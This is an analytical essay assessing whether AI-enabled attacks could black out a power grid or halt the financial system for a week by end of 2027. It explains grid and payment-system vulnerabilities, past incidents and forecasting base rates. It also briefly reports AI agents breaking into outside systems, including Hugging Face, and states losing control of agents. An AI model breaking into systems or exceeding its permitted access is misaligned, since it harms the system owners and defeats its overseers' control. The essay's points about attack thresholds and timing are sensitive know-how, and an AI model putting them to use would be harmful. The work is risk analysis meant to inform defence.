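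Suppose attackers need three days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company installs updates after 30 days, leaving it exposed for 27. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows only slightly, to 29 days. But a company that installs updates after two days would go from being safe to being exposed for a day. Faster attacks therefore matter most to organisations that used to patch just in time. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, and The Record reports that he has urged organisations to prepare.

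His colleague Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that a defender's agent causes harm if it wrongly disconnects a hospital's server, for example, whereas an attacker whose agent makes an error can usually try again. The FBI still wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically, but to require human approval for payments, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

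Defenders have one temporary advantage because the strongest hacking models are closed, so their developers can monitor users and refuse requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it in private. AISI found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the recent gap holds, an open model able to solve Zero Energy should appear in the first half of 2027, well within the period of Hinton's forecast.

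In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed models. Developers of open models could try to keep their models weaker at hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training data. AISI found that this kind of filtering works for biology in open models but does not necessarily withstand further training, so users may be able to restore the missing knowledge. Filtering might also work less well against hacking, because much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which developers would not want to remove.

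Power companies struggle to patch flaws before attackers exploit them, because updating a controller can mean stopping the equipment it runs. In *AI Attacks on OT* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026), the consultant Patrick Miller argues that operators whose control systems cannot meet a three-day patching deadline should concentrate on reducing their exposure to the internet. An agent scanning from abroad cannot directly reach a controller with no internet connection, even if the controller has a well-known flaw. The attacker would first have to get into the company's office network and find a way from there to the controller.

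## How an attack could black out a power grid

An attacker who controls a substation can cut power to the homes and businesses it supplies. Blacking out a region this way would require doing the same at every substation in it. The attacker could instead disturb the grid so badly that its own safety equipment shuts it down. That requires control of far fewer machines, but the result depends on how the rest of the grid responds.

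### Why supply and demand must match

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. Most large power stations use steam, gas or water to turn a heavy generator. These generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.

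When a power station fails, customers keep drawing as much power as before. The missing energy comes from the motion of the remaining generators, which slow down, much as a bicycle slows on a hill if the rider doesn't pedal harder. The frequency falls with them, at an initial rate of

f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the total rated output of the connected generators. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full output, so H × S is the total stored energy. The factor of 2 appears because a spinning machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of its energy.

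Suppose an isolated 30 GW system running at 50 Hz, with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, suddenly loses 3 GW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, too soon for control room operators to act.

The same loss in a 300 GW system would lower the frequency only a tenth as fast, which is one reason countries connect their grids. Solar panels and most wind turbines feed the grid through electronics and normally contribute no inertia, so the frequency falls faster when they replace conventional generators. If they replaced enough of them to halve H in the example, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

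In practice, other equipment does respond. Batteries can add power in less than a second, and generators running below their maximum open their valves within a few seconds. The operators of continental Europe's shared grid hold enough of this reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW, so they have already planned for a loss the size of a single power station, which is what an attacker would cause by shutting one down.

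### How protection contains a failure or spreads it

If the reserves are not enough, automatic switches disconnect some districts so that the rest can keep power. This is called load shedding, and in continental Europe it begins when the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz. An attack on power stations that ended this way would fit Hinton's "massive brownout" quite well.

Other automatic switches protect equipment. Running at the wrong speed or voltage can damage a generator, so a protective relay disconnects it when the readings leave a safe range. The remaining generators then have to supply more power, and the extra strain may push another one out of its safe range. A failure that spreads like this is called a cascade.

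The blackout that cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascading failure, not a cyberattack. In *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, an expert panel blamed a combination of technical failures and called the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years.

The trouble began with voltage, which varies from place to place, unlike frequency, which is nearly the same across the whole grid. At 12:32:57 a relay in the province of Granada detected too high a voltage and disconnected a transformer that was delivering 355 MW. Solar plants delivering another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and wind and solar plants delivering 928 MW in five provinces disconnected a second later. These plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and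 drove more plants over their limits. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, puts the total loss by 12:33:18 at 2.5 GW. Three seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, isolating the peninsula's grid.

Load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is designed to make up for a shortage of generation by disconnecting customers. Disconnecting them does not fix excess voltage and can even make it worse, because lightly loaded power lines tend to run at higher voltages.

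Several weaknesses had made Spain's grid vulnerable. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators would disconnect. Wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to changes in voltage. Staff had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers voltage, and only about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected when the cascade began. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

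Losing 2.5 GW, about a tenth of Spain's supply, was enough to black out two countries, so an attacker might not need to control very much. But the attacker would need to strike when the grid was already fragile, which is hard to recognise even for the people running it. ESIG reports that on the morning of the blackout, the Spanish grid operator checked the system and decided that it did not need to replace a power station in Andalusia that was out of service.

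### Getting the power back

More than 50 million people live in the area that lost power. According to Digital Substation, mainland Spain lost all of its demand, 25,638 MW, and mainland Portugal lost all of its 5,900 MW. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, after roughly 12 hours, and Spain's at 04:00, after roughly 15 and a half hours.

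It takes this long because most power stations need electricity to start, and their pumps, fans and control systems normally draw it from the grid. A few stations, often hydroelectric, can start from their own batteries or diesel engines, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these stations to energise a line to a second station, start that one, and then reconnect customers a block at a time. They enlarge this small island of working grid and eventually join it to others.

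Every step repeats the balancing problem on a smaller scale. If an island has 300 MW of generation and the operators reconnect 30 MW of customers at once, the shortfall is 10%, as in the earlier example, and the frequency falls just as fast if the inertia constant is the same. Reconnecting too many customers at once can shut down the island, and the operators then have to start again. Some of the first black starts in April 2025 failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly.

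Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbour's grid is still working. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later. Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and then received help through its lines to Spain. An attack that blacked out several neighbouring countries would take away some of this help.

Even when two national grids collapsed completely, the outage was over by the next morning because the equipment was largely intact. An outage would last several days only if something else delayed the recovery. Attackers might destroy large transformers, which are built to order and can take a year or more to replace. Restarts might also keep failing until the batteries that run the substations' switches and communications are empty, and crews would then have to travel to each site. Erased control software would slow the work further. Hinton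 did not say how long his brownout would last, and the week he mentioned was for the financial system.

### From the office network to the machinery

Power companies try to keep their operational technology on a separate network from their office computers. A firewall blocks every connection between the two networks that is not on an approved list, and engineers who need to cross it usually have to log in again with a different account. Some companies use links that can physically carry data in only one direction, so someone in the office can read a turbine's temperature but cannot send the turbine a command.

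An intruder who takes over the office network still has to cross this barrier, and crossing it isn't enough to cause a blackout. Controllers differ from site to site, protective relays act on their own measurements regardless of commands from the control room, and staff can often run the equipment by hand.

The targets of a coordinated attack on Polish energy companies in December 2025 included a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyberattack response team, describes suspicious activity in the plant's network between March and July and again late in the year. The attackers obtained administrator accounts that let them move freely between the company's computers, and they were particularly interested in machines whose names suggested a link to industrial control. On 29 December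 they tried to erase the company's data, but its security software blocked them, and their months of access to the office network had not given them a way to stop the plant.

The barrier often has exceptions that an attacker could use, because suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely and grid companies need readings from distant sites. Small unstaffed sites may have no office network for an attacker to cross first.

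### Attacks on the grids of Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of operators' computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Almost a year later, attackers switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv with malicious software built to send commands to grid equipment. Part of the city, accounting for about a fifth of its night-time electricity consumption, lost power for about an hour. The United States and Britain have attributed both attacks to Russian military intelligence.

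In both cases the attackers switched customers off directly and did not start a cascade, so the outages were limited to the area served by the equipment they controlled. The outages were short because most of that equipment still worked. The Iberian blackout, which was an accident, affected more than 200 people for every customer who lost power in the 2015 attack.

The attackers who targeted Poland reached more sites than those who targeted Ukraine, but achieved less. On the same day as the attempt on the large heat plant, they damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The local grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating power and no customer lost electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. Analyses indicate that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms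 had stopped at once.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another part of the operation, an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. There, the attackers did reach the operational technology. They got in from one of the wind farms over a private mobile data network that both sites used, bypassing the plant's firewall. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and locked the staff out of the controllers. The staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and the plant was soon running again. Customers had heat and electricity throughout.

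Maintenance was under way at the plant, so its managers first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. The investigation took more than three months. If something similar happened on a larger scale in late 2027, investigators might not know by the end of Hinton's period whether an AI system had played a part.

Polish officials have described the danger in stronger terms than the technical reports do. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks disclosed in January came "very close" to causing a "blackout" for almost 500,000 people. The large plant heats the homes of about that many customers, so the minister may have meant a local loss of supply. CERT Polska's findings do not show that the national grid was under threat. In July, Poland attributed the attacks disclosed in January to Russia's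 Federal Security Service, but CERT Polska has not said who attacked the smaller plant.

### People, agents and data centres

AI could contribute to a power failure if people used it to attack the grid, if an AI agent attacked the grid unprompted, or if large data centres suddenly disconnected from it. Hinton spoke of an attack, which Landymore interprets as covering the first two possibilities, but Hinton's quoted words don't specify who would be in charge.

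An attack by people using AI as a tool has the clearest precedents, because Ukraine and Poland show that skilled attackers can already reach the machinery. Much of the labour goes into studying the target. The attackers spent 11 days studying the smaller Polish plant before they struck, according to The Record. If an AI agent could do that work, one group could prepare attacks on many sites at the same time. Europe's reserves can cover a loss of 3 GW. If a typical wind or solar farm produced 30 MW, an attacker would have to stop 100 of them together to reach that limit. It is uncertain whether agents can do this work on real equipment, since the closest test, AISI's Cooling Tower, was a simulation.

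An agent attacking without instructions is less likely to cause a large blackout. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had no reason to cut power, so any damage would probably be accidental. It would resemble the contractor's mistake that the Polish managers suspected. One plant would stop briefly, and the grid's reserves would replace its output. A regional blackout would require many agents to make such errors at the same time, or one agent to make one while the grid was as fragile as Spain's was in April 2025.

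Data centres could cause a failure without any attack. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a fault occurred on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, a region with a great many data centres. About 3,800 MW of demand then moved to backup power, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). It was the largest such transfer seen by PJM, Wharton's employer, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 US states. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in two waves, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

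A fault like this makes the voltage dip briefly across the surrounding area. Data centres have equipment that protects their computers from such dips by switching to backup power, which *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) explains happens within a fraction of one cycle of the current. One building switching makes no difference to the grid, but when dozens switch together, power stations are suddenly generating far more than anyone is using, and the frequency rises. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* compares the loss of 1,500 MW of demand to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online, and the July event was two and a half times as large as that loss.

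In the isolated 30 GW system of the earlier example, losing 3.8 GW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.8 Hz per second. Virginia belongs to a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America, so the real effect was far smaller. PJM reports large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. The event is good evidence that one ordinary fault can disconnect thousands of megawatts of computers and that a large grid can absorb the shock. It does not show what a larger disconnection would do. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing facilities and expects to add up to 30 GW more by 2030.

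This differs from what Hinton described because nobody attacked anything, and the facilities would have behaved the same way whether they were training AI models, mining cryptocurrency or storing photographs. But if a data-centre failure did black out a region, many people would blame AI, and the blackout might have the political effect that Hinton expects from an attack.

Engineers can fix this fairly simply by setting the equipment to tolerate short dips before it switches. In May 2026 NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of North America's grids, issued its highest-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It set out seven actions for grid companies, including working with data centres on staying connected during faults, but the actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties. *NERC, PJM Advance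 Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM (2026) wants its rules to take effect on 16 January 2027. New facilities would have to comply before connecting, but existing ones would have at least a year, until just after the end of Hinton's period.

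## How the financial system could be down for a week

A regional power cut stops most electronic payments in the area, because card terminals, cash machines and phone masts need electricity. The financial system could also fail while the power stayed on. In his quoted remarks, Hinton does not specify which parts of the system he expects to stop, and some parts matter far more to daily life than others.

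### Which failures would stop everyday payments

When someone buys groceries by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. The bank checks its ledger, the database that records how much each customer has, and approves the payment within seconds. No money has reached the shop's bank yet. The card network later adds up what the banks owe one another, and they settle the difference through an interbank payment system, which the central bank usually runs.

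People would notice at once if a card network failed. On 1 June 2018 a faulty switch in a data centre disrupted Visa payments across Europe for about ten hours. About one in ten transactions failed, roughly 5 million in total, but shoppers could use cash or another company's card instead.

If a bank lost its ledger, its customers would lose card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals all at once, because the bank would have no record of how much money each of them had. Card networks can approve small purchases on a bank's behalf, but only for a while. Customers of other banks could still pay one another.

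A failure of interbank payments would delay wages and house purchases, and the banks' debts to one another would grow. Shoppers might not notice on the first day, because banks settle card purchases later. A failure of securities settlement, the exchange of shares and bonds for cash after a trade, would take even longer to affect shoppers. It would still be serious, because banks and investment funds borrow huge amounts of cash overnight against government bonds.

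The remaining weak point is the suppliers that many banks share, such as cloud companies and software makers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, says that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of outside suppliers and of proprietary and open-source software. A flaw in one widely used program could therefore stop several otherwise unconnected banks. Exploiting such a flaw is an easier way to cause a general failure than breaking into each bank separately.

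### How one bank can drain the others

Banks pay one another with reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. Each bank relies on incoming payments to replace what it sends out.

Suppose five banks each hold 15 billion in reserves and send every other bank 10 billion a day. Each pays out and takes in 40 billion, so its reserves stay the same. An attack then stops Bank A from sending payments. It can still receive them, because the central bank's computers record the incoming money whatever state Bank A's own computers are in.

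Each of the other four banks still pays out 40 billion a day but now takes in only 30 billion. Each ends the first day with 5 billion and, if payments are spread evenly, runs out halfway through the second. By then, all 75 billion of the five banks' reserves is in Bank A's account, where nobody can use it.

The four healthy banks could protect themselves if they stopped paying Bank A. Each would then pay out and take in 30 billion a day, and their reserves would stop draining, though Bank A's customers would not receive their wages. But the banks must know which bank is in trouble. If Bank B's managers panic and stop paying everyone, the remaining three banks each pay out 40 billion a day and take in 20 billion, and their reserves last three-quarters of a day.

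Central banks can deal with this by lending to the four banks. Covering five days would take 35 billion for each bank, or 140 billion in total. The banks could repay the loans as soon as Bank A recovered and sent its backlog of payments.

### The New York Fed's estimate

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, simulated a major bank being unable to send payments. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the system that carries most large payments between American financial institutions, about $2.8 trillion a day. For each of the five most active banks and each day of the year, they removed every payment that bank had sent and recalculated how much money the other banks would have had left that evening.

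The researchers counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. That is unusually low for the bank but can still be far from zero. On average, only 6% of institutions were impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank, because the largest banks send so much of their money to one another. The journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), puts the average at 31% of the network.

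An outage at a shared supplier could do more damage than one at any single bank. When the researchers simulated disabling all the clients of one data-management company that serves large and medium-sized banks, an average of 60% of bank assets were affected. On 23 of the year's 250 working days, disabling a well-chosen group of small banks, 24 on average, would have impaired one of the top five banks. Attacking two dozen small banks at once is the sort of work that AI makes easier, though an attacker would also need to know a great deal about that day's payments to choose the right ones.

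The study also covers an outage almost as long as the week Hinton describes. With one large bank unable to make payments for five days, the impaired share of assets rose from just over 30% to almost 60%. By the fifth day, 37% of institutions had negative balances, and restoring the impaired banks' reserves to the researchers' threshold would have taken $1 trillion, up from $122 billion on the first day.

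This scenario assumes that other banks keep paying the stricken bank all week and that the Federal Reserve does nothing, both of which are unlikely. Eisenbach and colleagues also modelled banks that react by holding on to their money. Their reaction impaired only slightly more banks, but the missed payments could exceed two and a half days of American economic output. Most of the payments they held back were transfers between banks, which are easier than millions of customers' bills to handle another way.

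An attack on the worst day of the year for a given bank had an effect about 63% greater than one on an average day. In a later paper, *When It Rains, It Pours* (2022), the same economists found that the potential damage is systematically greater when financial conditions are already strained.

These are good estimates of how far the trouble would spread after a successful attack, at least with the reserves that banks held in 2018, but they don't cover how hard the attack would be. An impaired bank can also stay open, and many of its customers might notice nothing.

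### Attacks and failures since 2023

On 31 January 2023, criminals locked computers at ION Cleared Derivatives, whose software banks and brokers use to process trades in futures and options. Staff at the 42 affected customers went back to recording and matching trades by hand, and ION began to reconnect customers about a week later. The American derivatives regulator had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions because some firms could not supply accurate data on time. A week-long outage at a financial supplier has therefore already happened, but it affected a specialised market and the public barely noticed.

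That November a similar attack hit the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, the Chinese bank that is the world's largest by assets. The firm settles trades in US government bonds for other investors. It disconnected its systems, and a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The firm owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank through which it settled its trades, until its parent company sent cash. This was a small-scale version of the drain in the example above, and one rich parent company could stop it. The firm cleared the trades made on the day of the attack and the financing trades made the day after, although repairing its systems took longer.

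On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the computers running again. Employees at some banks could not log in, and some customers lost card payments or banking apps for hours. The main card networks and interbank systems kept working.

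CrowdStrike's failure is the best evidence that one supplier can disrupt many companies in a single morning. Recovery was fairly easy, though, because the data on the computers was intact and engineers knew the cause within hours. An attacker would try to damage the banks' data and hide the cause.

### What could make an outage last a week

Banks continuously copy their ledgers to a second data centre, which protects them against a fire or a flood but not against false entries, because the system copies those too. Banks therefore also keep older backups that nobody can alter. To recover, a bank has to load a backup made before the attack and then re-enter every payment since.

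To restore its records, a bank needs a backup the intruder hasn't altered, which can be hard to identify. Eisenbach and colleagues cite a 2020 industry report in which financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. By then, a bank might have hundreds of nightly backups and no quick way to tell which had been altered. If it reopened with the wrong balances, it would send payments it could not simply take back, since payments over Fedwire are final.

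Other companies may also cut their connections to the bank and refuse to restore them until outside specialists have checked its systems. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, just as a break-in could. Morina (2026) reports in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* that in October 2026 security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. A payment company that took its systems offline on this advice could cause an outage even if no attacker had got in.

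Central-bank lending would be much less useful here than in the five-bank example, because it can replace missing reserves but cannot establish which customer owns what. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to declare a bank holiday, closing the banks while they repair their records. The United States deliberately closed all its banks for a week in March 1933. In Ireland, a strike closed most banks for about six months in 1970. People kept paying with cheques that nobody could yet cash, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. This would be harder in a country that has mostly given up cheques.

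A general outage of this length would be hard to cause. Banks keep separate ledgers, often on different software, and the card networks run separately from the interbank systems, so an attacker would have to corrupt several of them or find a supplier with deep access to many. Under an American scheme called Sheltered Harbor, banks store an encrypted copy of their customers' accounts every night in a vault cut off from their networks. Central banks can also act quickly when the records are sound. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged offices and communications in lower Manhattan.

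Manual processing works in fewer cases, because clerks can match trades by hand, as they did for ION's customers, but cannot approve millions of card purchases. Switching to another electronic system can strain banks' reserves. CHIPS, a private American payment system, reduces the money banks have to move by netting their payments. If one bank owes another 100 and is owed 90, only 10 has to move. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that if CHIPS failed and banks sent everything over Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times their reserves.

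A long outage at one large bank, or at a supplier to many small banks, is much easier to explain than a week in which nobody can pay for anything.

### What regulators did about frontier AI in 2026

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the British Treasury and the FCA, the country's financial conduct regulator, judged in a joint statement that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), the IMF says that attacks could spread quickly through shared infrastructure and common suppliers, and that attacks and automated defences could move too fast for people to respond.

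At the end of August, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". In the FSB's letter (2026), he also describes markets as vulnerable to a disorderly fall in prices, and the New York economists expect a cyberattack to do most harm when markets are strained.

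Officials have less evidence about actual attacks than about the models' abilities. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report by the European Union's systemic risk board (ESRB), concludes that the models can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious, but says that data on their real-world use is limited. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents, including the AI agents' break-ins, to illustrate how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups. It says that AI developments are making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability.

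Much of the practical work in Britain is sharing information and rehearsing for disruptions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England set up a forum in July where financial firms with access to advanced models meet regulators and the NCSC. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. In December the authorities are due to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once, and the Bank's 2027 resilience test will include a frontier AI scenario.

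In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. However, a firm could have answered "moderate" if it expected little more than a larger security budget. The stress test will be more informative about recovery, because firms will have to work out how they would restore their services and how long it would take. It cannot show how likely an attack is, because the scenario assumes one has happened.

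Business Quarter also reports that a consultation on how banks should manage cyber risk is open until 26 February 2027. The proposed guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules. Any weaknesses the 2027 test exposes will probably take months to repair, so many repairs may come too late to help prevent an incident by the end of 2027, the period Hinton's warning covers.

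## How likely such an incident is by the end of 2027

Hinton's forecast has a deadline but doesn't define which incidents would count. To be checkable, it needs a minimum size, a minimum duration and a rule for the extent to which AI must have caused the incident.

### A test for each scenario

A power grid failure could reasonably count as Chernobyl-scale if at least 10 million people lost all or part of their supply and the grid took more than 12 hours to return to normal. The Iberian blackout of 2025 was large enough, but the 2015 attack in Ukraine was far too small. A financial incident could count if at least half the adults in one G20 country were unable to pay by card or bank transfer for seven days in a row. The attacks on ION and ICBC and the CrowdStrike failure all fell well short of that.

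Researchers have studied much larger disasters than the test proposed here requires. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the AI policy research group GovAI in July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. He puts this at about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack so far. In the 2015 attack, customers lost at most 1.35 million hours of supply in total. A week for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. The test requires at most about 90 times as much as the 2015 attack, if everyone waits the full 12 hours.

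The rule about cause is harder to write. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American research organisation RAND, asked volunteer forecasters *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) and accepted AI-written phishing messages as a substantial use of AI. Few attackers will work without such help by late 2027, so under that rule almost any successful cyberattack would fulfil Hinton's forecast, including one that would have succeeded without AI. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, excludes cases in which people merely use AI as a tool. That seems too strict, because Hinton's words could cover hackers who use AI.

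A fairer rule is to count an attack only if an AI system, whether or not someone directed it, carried out steps without which the attack would probably have failed or stayed much smaller. A mass disconnection of data centres like the one in Virginia would not count.

### Why the cause may stay in dispute

Investigators could need much of 2028 to apply such a rule. After the Iberian blackout, senior officials wondered whether hackers had caused it, and Spain's top criminal court quickly opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The Spanish grid operator reported the next day that it had found no intrusion. The European expert panel did not publish its full explanation until 2026.

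Establishing what part an AI system played is even harder. A victim's logs record which commands reached its computers, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent chose them. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so outsiders could read their reasoning. But if attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, only they have the transcripts.

Intent may be just as unclear. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raises the possibility that a state that had already hacked into another country's food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. A state that had attacked on purpose could also claim that it had lost control of an agent. It therefore makes sense to count an incident only if it begins by 31 December 2027, but to allow another year for evidence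 about its cause.

### From past frequency to a probability

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it for whatever is different now. If an event happens at random once every T years on average, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The period from 3 November 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 1.16 years. An event that happens on average once every 20 years has a chance of 1 − e^(−1.16/20), or about 6%, of happening in that time. If AI made such events five times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 25%.

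These rates are only illustrative. No known cyberattack has caused a blackout that would pass the 10-million-person test, so nobody can measure how often one happens. The Ukrainian attack of December 2015 was the first known to cut off a power supply, and about 11 years have passed since then without a large one. If the true rate were once in 20 years, a gap that long would have a 58% chance of occurring. At once in ten years it would still have a 33% chance, and it fits a rate of once in a century even better. The starting rate is therefore very uncertain, and so is the number by which AI multiplies it:

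| Rate without AI | Chance by end of 2027, no increase | Five times the rate | Twenty times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| Once in 50 years | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| Once in 20 years | 6% | 25% | 69% |

Hinton's "we'll see" sounds nearly certain. To be 90% sure of an event in 1.16 years, a forecaster would have to expect about two a year, which is 40 times the rate in the bottom row.

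A low starting rate has better historical support. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) found that only eight of 873 cyber operations between 2005 and 2023 sabotaged energy infrastructure or destroyed its data, and none of the eight caused lasting disruption. Johansmeyer considers a cyberattack that blacks out tens of millions of people highly improbable. But his data end before AI agents could carry out most of an attack, so they are good evidence about the rate without AI and very weak evidence about how much AI would raise it.

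### How much AI raises the rate

Much of the disagreement about Hinton's date is about this multiplier. One of the few attempts to estimate it concerns worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The NotPetya worm of 2017 caused roughly $10 billion in damage and infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, so a worm could plausibly cause Hinton's financial scenario. NotPetya relied on attack code that had leaked from the NSA, and the main obstacle to repeating the attack is writing code of that quality.

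Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examined how the risk would change if AI removed much of that obstacle. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They asked respondents to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such code in three months, using open-weight models without safeguards. The answers implied a risk about three to five times as high as without further AI progress.

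That is close to the fivefold increase in the illustration, but only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they were describing a hypothetical world. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Mythos models became much better at writing attack code in 2026. They do not think the condition has been met, because nobody has publicly released a Mythos model without strong safeguards.

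The multiplier could be smaller for the grid. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make an attack causing $100 billion in losses possible. The attackers would have to coordinate very different skills at dozens or hundreds of sites. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation deters them outside a war. An attack causing $10 billion in losses appears much easier, and the grid test can be met with smaller losses. Johansmeyer notes that the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion.

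Better defences could lower the multiplier, but perhaps not soon enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, though most also expected it to improve every kind of cyber defence.

### What forecasters have predicted

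Several groups have forecast large AI-caused incidents, although none of their questions matches Hinton's two scenarios. The most useful forecast is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Both groups most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, which is close to what Hinton fears.

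The experts and the superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by each group's estimate that it will ever happen gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. If that probability is spread evenly over the years, roughly 4% falls within the period of Hinton's forecast. This calculation is crude, and the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the models that solved Zero Energy, so its members might give a higher figure today.

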